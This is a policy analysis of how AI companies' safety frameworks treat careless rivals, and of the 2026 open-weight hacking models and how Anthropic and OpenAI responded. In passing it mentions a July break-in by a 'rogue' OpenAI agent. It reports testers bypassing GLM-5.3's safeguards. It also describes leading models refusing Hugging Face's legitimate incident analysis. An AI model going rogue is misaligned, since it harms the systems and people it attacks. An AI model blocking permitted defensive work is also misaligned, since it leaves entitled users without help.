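The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers two levels of chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them, and the automation of research, but not hacking. Anthropic deals with other harms under separate rules, so it could loosen its filters against cyberattacks and still comply with the table.

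### If a rival at the frontier is careless

Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with three commitments that depend on its competitors. They are in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The latest version is 3.4, from July, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. Two of the commitments can require a delay, both for "highly capable" models, by which Anthropic means models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The table shows what the policy requires of Anthropic once it has such a model or is about to have one. Only the first two rows are in the appendix, and the others follow from what it leaves out.

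| Rivals that have such a model or soon will | Anthropic's commitment to delay |
|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| One or more, all careful on strong evidence | Delay as needed until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| One or more, at least one of them careless | None |
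| Anthropic can't tell | None |

The remaining commitment applies at any level of capability. If a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt for no more effort or money, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

Suppose four rivals are each about to have a highly capable model, and three of them are careful. Anthropic promises to delay only if all the relevant rivals are careful, so it would not be committed to delaying in this case. It would still have to try to copy any better protections the other three had, where that was affordable.

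Suppose that Anthropic is well ahead and has stopped to finish its safety work, and a careless rival then closes the gap. Anthropic's commitment ends once it loses its lead, even if the safety work is unfinished. A purely selfish leader does much the same in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, so when the danger is great enough, this part of the appendix may require little more than Anthropic would do for profit alone.

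Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. It also doesn't define "soon" or a significant lead in months, so it is unclear whether a free model nine months behind would count as a rival. Both cases that require a delay also require strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty favours going ahead.

The company has some duties even when it has no commitment to delay. If it judges that AI is imposing a high risk across the industry, and justifies its decision partly by pointing to other developers' models, it must publish

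- what it knows about how its capabilities and protections compare with theirs
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review. In July, however, Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the fully unredacted report, and now requires only that at least 200 do. These rules don't prevent a bad decision, but they make it more visible inside the company and harder for two people to make alone.

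### The threshold that starts the commitments

A rival can be very dangerous without meeting Anthropic's definition of highly capable. A free model that helps a novice build a biological weapon, but can't speed up AI research much, falls outside the table. The clause is about a race towards AI that improves AI, so it has little bearing on a competitor that takes away customers by refusing fewer requests.

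Anthropic will treat the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better methods, they would have to improve about 81-fold in a year.

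The July revision clarified that AI's contribution alone is not enough to meet the threshold. Suppose other sources of progress slow, so that models would improve only threefold in a year without AI's help, and AI brings the figure back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, since a ninefold improvement is two threefold improvements in a row, but the threshold isn't met because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue without ever accelerating. Still, the change makes the commitments start later than they would under a simple test of AI's contribution.

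On 10 November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with the earlier ones. In October Anthropic had stated that none of its current models exceeded the threshold, and it later wrote that it might "imminently" meet it. The day before the 10 November filing, it published an assessment of its newest model, Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

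*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used the private version of Anthropic's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. With a margin this small, when a commitment takes effect depends on how someone measures progress.

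If a highly capable model is now close, Anthropic has to decide which case in the table applies to it. It probably can't count as the leader, because the top American companies are so close together. It would then have to delay only if it had strong evidence that every rival about to reach the same point was careful. Anthropic told shareholders it was still evaluating the implications. Outsiders will struggle to check its decision because it rests on forecasts. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of those forecasts.

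### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind left itself more freedom than OpenAI did. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's procedures "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't require itself to confirm what a rival had done, announce any change of its own or stay more careful than the rival.

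Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes a comparison with rivals in its definition of danger. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios. If a competitor's free model already makes the scenario possible, Meta's isn't unique, and Meta may never have to stop. It wouldn't need to invoke an exception, so it would have nothing to announce, and the public might learn less than it would from a clause like OpenAI's, even if both companies released the same model.

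xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used fixed numbers in its August 2025 framework. For example, a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests in tests before release. A careless rival doesn't change that figure. But a company can revise its own framework, and one that sets a loose limit to begin with has less need for an exception.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic argues that pausing alone would leave the world less safe, and the race models partly support this. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a careful team that slows down makes a reckless team more likely to win. But in Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone hurts itself and still benefits everyone else by making a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic's argument depends on the assumption that its work at the frontier prevents a good deal of harm, through its safety research or its influence on others.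 That may be true, but Anthropic has an interest in believing it.

Honesty is another argument for the change. If Anthropic would have broken its promise once a rival pulled ahead, it was better to admit this early, while employees could still decide whether to stay and governments could still plan for it. People can rely more on a conditional promise that the company keeps than on an absolute one that it breaks. But people make promises partly so that changing their minds later will be harder. Anthropic withdrew this promise before the situation it feared had arisen, so nobody found out whether the company would have kept it.

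Some outsiders had taken Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a firm commitment. In the discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter recalls asking Anthropic employees about the company's vague assurances that it wouldn't push AI capabilities forward. In almost every conversation, the employees said that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter made an exception for Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee whose statements had seemed consistent over the years. Another comment disputes that he was consistent, because he had written a report recommending "if-then commitments", in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a model has a dangerous ability.

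One person's memory of private conversations can't show how many people at Anthropic saw the policy this way. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also writes that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but thinks its exact wording matters less than usual because flexibility is its basic design principle. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July, which supports his point, although some of the revisions made the policy stricter.

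This also weakens the business case, which relies partly on responsible practices to attract staff. A recruit who accepts lower pay because of a written promise now has to consider that the company may rewrite it. The next promise will then do less to attract recruits, so the company has less commercial reason to make a demanding one. GovAI also notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on frameworks of this kind, so the example matters well beyond one company's employees.

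Another objection is that competitor clauses reward carelessness, though this applies better to some clauses than to others. Under OpenAI's clause, if a company drops its safeguards, OpenAI may lower some of its own. The careless company then looks less bad by comparison and loses fewer cautious customers. Under Anthropic's old promise to pause, a careless rival could have gained even more, because Anthropic might have stopped while the rival went on. Anthropic's new appendix offers rivals something in return for being careful. If all the leading companies can show that they are careful, Anthropic will hold itself to their standard and delay if it falls short. That gives a company a reason to be careful if it would like everyone to slow down, but not if it doesn't care about safety or its business is to sell what others refuse to sell.

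Careful but secretive companies are also a problem, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about them that they may not want to share. Unless competitors can inspect one another, the conditions for a delay may never hold, even if every company would have met them.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, publicly condemned the company's pursuit of AI that can improve itself. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI is the company's competitive advantage. He calls Anthropic the worst offender in taking this risk. Tegmark is criticizing the race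 rather than the wording of the appendix, but if he is right, the company has a strong motive to read its commitments narrowly.

Mowshowitz (2026), who has less of a campaigner's interest in the answer, reads Anthropic's share prospectus similarly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he takes the company to be telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of building AI. On that reading, the ability Anthropic says it needs to survive commercially also triggers its commitments to delay. He also concluded that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. A month later Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed its next model, so Mowshowitz was too pessimistic about what the company would choose to do. He may still be right that it won't promise to slow down alone.

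## What happened in 2026 when capable models were released with weak safeguards?

Most competitor clauses cover a careless rival that might appear in the future. Two such rivals appeared in hacking in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese companies Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai) and Moonshot AI published models that could do part of a skilled attacker's work and rarely refused to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted similar abilities in their own models. The following months are therefore the nearest thing to a direct test of whether careful companies keep their safeguards when customers can go elsewhere.

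### A head start for defenders

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could, by itself, build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break in. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up and wanted defenders to have the ability before attackers did, so it gave the model to trusted security teams through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

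That figure counts discovered flaws, which stay dangerous until the software's maker fixes them and users install the fixes. Chmura expected attacks on known but unfixed flaws to increase over the following months.

Anthropic's restraint already had a commercial cost, since its customers wanted the model and a competitor had something similar to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, tested both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with filters against misuse, so the first pressure on Anthropic came from a fairly careful company.

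### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested it on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the official fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Across all its hacking tests, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

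CAISI switched off the American companies' outer filters for these tests to measure what the models could do at their best. Ordinary users got less hacking help from GPT-5.5 than it gave in the tests, and they could not get Mythos Preview at all. The gap between what an anonymous attacker could get from the American models and from GLM-5.2 was therefore smaller than the gap in scores, and may have favoured GLM-5.2.

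GLM-5.2 had some safeguards. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, also reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models.

UK AISI estimated the lag in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI trusts the second estimate less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. A full run on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with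 $85 with the older Anthropic models that matched it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th. The British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined it together before that date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts its ExploitBench score at 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the top American models as 76.2%. Kimi K3 was never able to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

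On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers did not estimate its lag in months, but its ExploitBench score was well below CAISI's score for Mythos Preview, which was then three months old.

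### Hugging Face turns to a Chinese model

After the break-in by OpenAI's models in July, Hugging Face asked the leading American models to help analyse data from the attack. They refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. *AsiaOne's Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent (2026)* quotes Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, saying that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones".

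Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, since his company distributes them. Still, the refusal was a failure, because a legitimate customer who urgently needed help was blocked by a safeguard against misuse and turned to a competitor. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, called this an "asymmetric disadvantage" because safety rules hold back defenders while attackers use whatever capable model is available.

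The number of other security teams that switched is much harder to determine. AsiaOne describes fears that safeguards could drive customers to Chinese suppliers, but names no other security team that moved and gives no count. GLM-5.2 climbed the usage charts of OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models, but those charts don't separate security work from other uses. GLM-5.2's coding ability and low price also attracted customers who had never encountered a cyber filter.

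Zhipu's finances are no better as a measure. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a hundredth of the annual rate Anthropic was approaching by the end of that year. Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in mid-July, but investors were presumably buying a fast-growing AI company, whatever they thought of its models' refusals. The revenue figure also understates the pressure on careful developers, because a security team that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines may stop paying Anthropic without paying Zhipu anything.

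Some defenders may have looked elsewhere in June because a US government order had taken Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. About 100 security leaders protested in an open letter that the order hurt defenders, as Stan reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026). Nobody has separated customers lost to that order from customers lost to Anthropic's own filters. The Hugging Face case shows that a company can lose business because of its safeguards, but not how much it loses in total.

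### GLM-5.3 reaches the level of Mythos Preview

On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Zhipu tested and strengthened its protections. Baptista and Chen list these protections as screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

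Even Zhipu had adopted some of its more careful rivals' practices, but only for two weeks, because, as it acknowledged, it couldn't control what people did with the weights after publication. It presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's handling of Mythos, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws.

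Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks deliberately. But the company's own description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, states that the ability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Zhipu wanted a stronger coding model that could find vulnerabilities, and its skill at exploiting them grew faster than planned. It also gives these scores from Zhipu's own run of ExploitBench:

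| Model | Who could use it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, by download | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, by download after the delay | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public, with protections designed to block cyber work | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Registered organisations | 78.0% |

The gap between the best open model and the best closed one shrank from about 46 points to 24 in a month. On another test, of finding known flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and narrowly beat both American models.

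Outside testers confirmed the jump in hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September that found GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, an AI security firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model.

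Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference small enough to be chance (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.3's weights were public by early September, so Project Glasswing's partners had a head start of a little under five months. On a broader index that combines several hacking tests, GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

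In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but also helps defenders. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it competes with Zhipu and gains when customers think open models are dangerous, but CAISI and Irregular reached similar views about the model's ability.

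Blanco reports that by 6 October, after more than a month of free downloads, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues that this weakens the case for banning them. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that the most alarming forecasts predicted harm too soon, but it doesn't prove the model is safe, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

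A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, goes further than Lambert and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should focus on making computer systems more secure. That may be right over several years, by which time a home computer might run a model like Mythos. But if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, defenders would have had no head start on fixing their systems.

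### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

When a company starts answering requests it used to refuse, it may be correcting a mistake or weakening a protection, depending on who gets the new answers. If a known security firm gets help that an anonymous user still can't get, the company has mostly reduced mistaken refusals, but if everyone gets that help, it has weakened the protection.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June, a week after GLM-5.2's release, that OpenAI had made its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable. By August, both OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using their models with the strongest exploit skills. If that rule covered GPT-5.5-Cyber, the change mainly helped users whom OpenAI could identify. The timing doesn't show that GLM-5.2 caused the change. Axios compared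 the improved model with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and OpenAI had good reason to compete with Anthropic for security customers even without GLM-5.2.

OpenAI kept its filters for the general public. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol still had protections designed to block cyber work, and it refused requests from Hugging Face. OpenAI responded on 21 July by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users more of its models' abilities. It did not announce any loosening of the filters for other users. Its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 in August by warning that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Two weeks later OpenAI decided that its own Astra model needed stronger safeguards, and it doesn't appear to have used its competitor clause.

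Anthropic kept its restrictions too. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public but routed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and it limited access to Mythos 5 so that it could monitor and block dangerous requests. The routing is a crude protection because it gives worse answers to honest defenders as well as attackers. At the end of September, two months after the Hugging Face refusals and a few weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Claude's safeguards still withstood Fasano and colleagues' tests.

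In December Anthropic tightened its rules further. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the company would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. This came after reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Customers with legitimate reasons to do this work will also lose access, even if they are vetted.

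The clearest commercial response to unrestrained rivals was to split the market by offering the public a guarded product and vetted customers a more permissive one. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, recommended roughly this in July, when he urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to "rethink the architecture of access rather than abandon safety". The examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google did the same.

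The earlier reputation formula helps explain why splitting the market appeals to a company that wants to stay careful. In the example with an unrestrained rival, a company earned $60 million a year by staying safe and $100 million by following the rival, so staying safe paid only if the chance of discovery was at least 7.4% a year. Suppose trusted access wins back $30 million of the lost profit, after the cost of vetting. The company now earns $90 million by staying safe, and the threshold falls to 0.111 × (100/90 − 1), or about 1.2%. Most of the customers who left because of the safeguards have returned, so dropping the safeguards would add only $10 million a year.

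Vetting also weakens security less than loosening the filter would. In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter stopped 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 honest ones. If vetted users had sent 2,000 of those 5,000, exempting them would remove two fifths of the mistakes, and the filter would still stop the 95 malicious requests. The new risk is that an attacker could steal or fraudulently obtain an approved account and so gain access to the permissive model.

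But trusted access doesn't reach everyone. Hugging Face gained access after it had already turned to GLM-5.2, and a company under attack can't wait for approval. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may never apply. Vetting also doesn't help with customers who want to keep sensitive data on their own machines or pay less. Zhipu's complaint that restricted access favours large and well-connected defenders has some merit, even though its alternative gives attackers the same tool.

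### Moonshot removes some hacking ability

Moonshot changed course when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and from the simulated environments it practised in, while keeping general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The restricted model still scored higher than Kimi K3.

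Limiting a model's hacking ability is a more suitable protection for an open-weight model than a refusal, because it is harder to undo. Moonshot could probably also give up some of that ability without losing much of what customers pay for, since most of them use such a model for ordinary programming and office work.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a permissive form of the marginal-risk argument, because the frontier includes closed models such as Mythos 5, which attackers can't freely use. An open model could match Mythos 5 without extending the frontier, and so give everyone an ability that had been available only to registered organisations. The limit also rises whenever an American company builds a more powerful model.

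Moonshot may have had other reasons. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. A company that publishes its weights worldwide has an obvious interest in avoiding such rules. But Moonshot must have filtered its training data well before the draft appeared, so the draft can't have prompted the decision unless the company knew it was coming. Foreign testers had also drawn attention to Kimi K3's hacking ability in July, and Moonshot may have wanted to avoid the kind of publicity GLM-5.3 received. There is no sign that customers asked for the change.

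UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot published the weights in November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a model from June, on the institute's new simulated networks. Martin reports that on a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but failed. These are too few attempts to show which model is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

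Neither model got through UK AISI's hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed. The institute therefore thinks the lag of roughly four to seven months has broadly held. The networks had no human defenders, and the institute cautions that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended organisation.

Moonshot held back some of what it could have released, but its filtering achieved little in absolute terms, because anyone could still download roughly the ability that Anthropic had been guarding since June. The test doesn't show that the filtering failed, since UK AISI compared the model with Mythos 5 and not with the unfiltered version, which might have done better still.

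### Why the safeguards may have survived

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their public filters against hacking through the second half of 2026, even though hacking was where an unrestrained rival put them under the most commercial pressure. Customers may be part of the reason, since cautious businesses buy from both companies. But governments were watching hacking more closely than almost any other use of AI, and a company under that scrutiny might keep its filters even if every customer wanted them gone. The US government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market in June, and in August the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. Anthropic's December restriction also followed government pressure.

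The American companies also still had better models. A security team that needed the strongest tool had to accept their conditions, however well GLM-5.3 performed. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts the most trouble when competition leaves a careful supplier no profit to give up. A lead of several months probably kept Anthropic and OpenAI some distance from that point. If a free model matched theirs, the customers who now put up with vetting would find it much less attractive.

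Customers also had little time to switch. By early December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about three months and K3.1 Pro's for about one. A business with a yearly contract might not yet have reached its renewal date, and a security team needs time to test a new model before relying on it.

Hacking may also be a poor guide to biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Far more businesses need help with hacking than with dangerous viruses, so biology filters probably lose fewer sales and should be easier to keep. But a head start is worth less in biology, so a careful developer's restraint would achieve less if a rival released the same ability without safeguards.

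The next comparison may come in 2027, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of late 2026. Those closed models include the two that got through UK AISI's hardest network.

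## Has competition reduced AI companies' safety work?

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their public filters against hacking in 2026, but filters are the part of safety work that outsiders can check most easily. A company under pressure could keep its filters but spend less on testing, research or staff. Whether this has happened is hard to find out because the companies publish very little about their safety spending.

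### What the companies disclose

Even a published safety budget could be misleading. If a company spends $10 billion one year, with 10% going to safety, and $30 billion the next, with 5% going to safety, its safety budget grows from $1 billion to $1.5 billion while safety's share of spending halves. The total determines how much safety work gets done, but the share is a better guide to the company's priorities.

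The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on safety. For the index, the institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Five answered the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but only Zhipu gave a number. It reported ten or more people working on the safety of its current products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't give their sizes.

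The Index also counts each company's published papers on technical research into extreme risks. These figures are totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The four companies published a combined 39 papers in 2024 and 39 in 2025, with Anthropic's increase offsetting declines at the other three. At the pace of early 2026, they would publish about 55 this year, so published research has not collapsed. Alibaba published four papers over the whole period, and xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral published none. The count is rough because the institute took it over from another compiler in mid-2025 and companies don't publish everything they do.

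Whether Anthropic's safety publishing grew or shrank depends on whether it is measured in total or per employee. The number of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, but the company grew from fewer than 200 employees to about 2,300, so its output fell from at least 3.5 papers per 100 employees to about 0.9. Many of the new employees presumably sell or maintain products, so this drop doesn't show that its researchers lost interest in safety.

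The available figures for safety spending are also totals, and they cover only grants to outsiders. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to an alignment research fund that UK AISI created, and Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. For comparison, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Grants are probably a small part of these companies' safety spending, but the companies don't publish the rest.

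In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, which would study how to control AI more capable than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. OpenAI's monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing costs of the work it covers, not to the company's whole computing budget.

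Safety teams also have to keep up with faster progress. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, the company's safety researchers have about half as long to study each advance before the next one arrives. Safety work could therefore fall behind even if spending on it rose.

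### Shorter tests and late reports

The best evidence that competition has reduced safety work concerns testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3 model before its planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough, and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

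OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for tests a computer can run and score, but people looking for unexpected behaviour still need time. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

In the institute's 2026 survey, two companies said the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. That is longer than some o3 testers had and much shorter than six months, though the two sources' figures may not be quite comparable. OpenAI also said that outside testers finished only after many teams inside the company had started using the model. Such testing can protect the public, but it comes too late to prevent an accident inside the company, like the one OpenAI had in July.

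Some companies published safety reports late or not at all. Developers usually release each important model with a model card or system card that describes its dangerous capabilities and how they tested it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) quotes a Google executive, Tulsee Doshi, who called the release experimental and said Google had already tested the model for safety. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

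When a report is late, outsiders can't tell whether the company skipped the tests or just hasn't published the results. By the time the report appears, customers are already using the model. In the reputation formula, late reports lower q, the chance that somebody discovers a cut in safety work.

OpenAI has also continued to reorganise its safety staff. In February 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team of six or seven people and called this a routine reorganisation. Breaking up a team doesn't necessarily end its work. In the survey, OpenAI listed eight areas of technical safety research, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep AI systems under control. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

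### What the AI Safety Index measures

Seven outside experts grade the companies for the Index, using 37 indicators. In July 2026 they gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Zhipu and Alibaba received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, grades had fallen for OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek and risen only for Meta.

The four companies may have received lower grades without doing less safety work. The institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the new edition, which could have lowered a company's grade even if its other practices hadn't changed. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objects that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their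 own safety controls.

The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, though this may not yet have changed how much the companies spend on safety.

A more basic limitation is that the Index's evidence is too early to show how companies respond to unrestrained rivals. The institute stopped collecting it on 3 June, 13 days before Zhipu published GLM-5.2, so the grades describe companies that were competing hard with one another but had not yet had to respond to that summer's open-weight hacking models.

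### A pause at OpenAI and a delay at Anthropic

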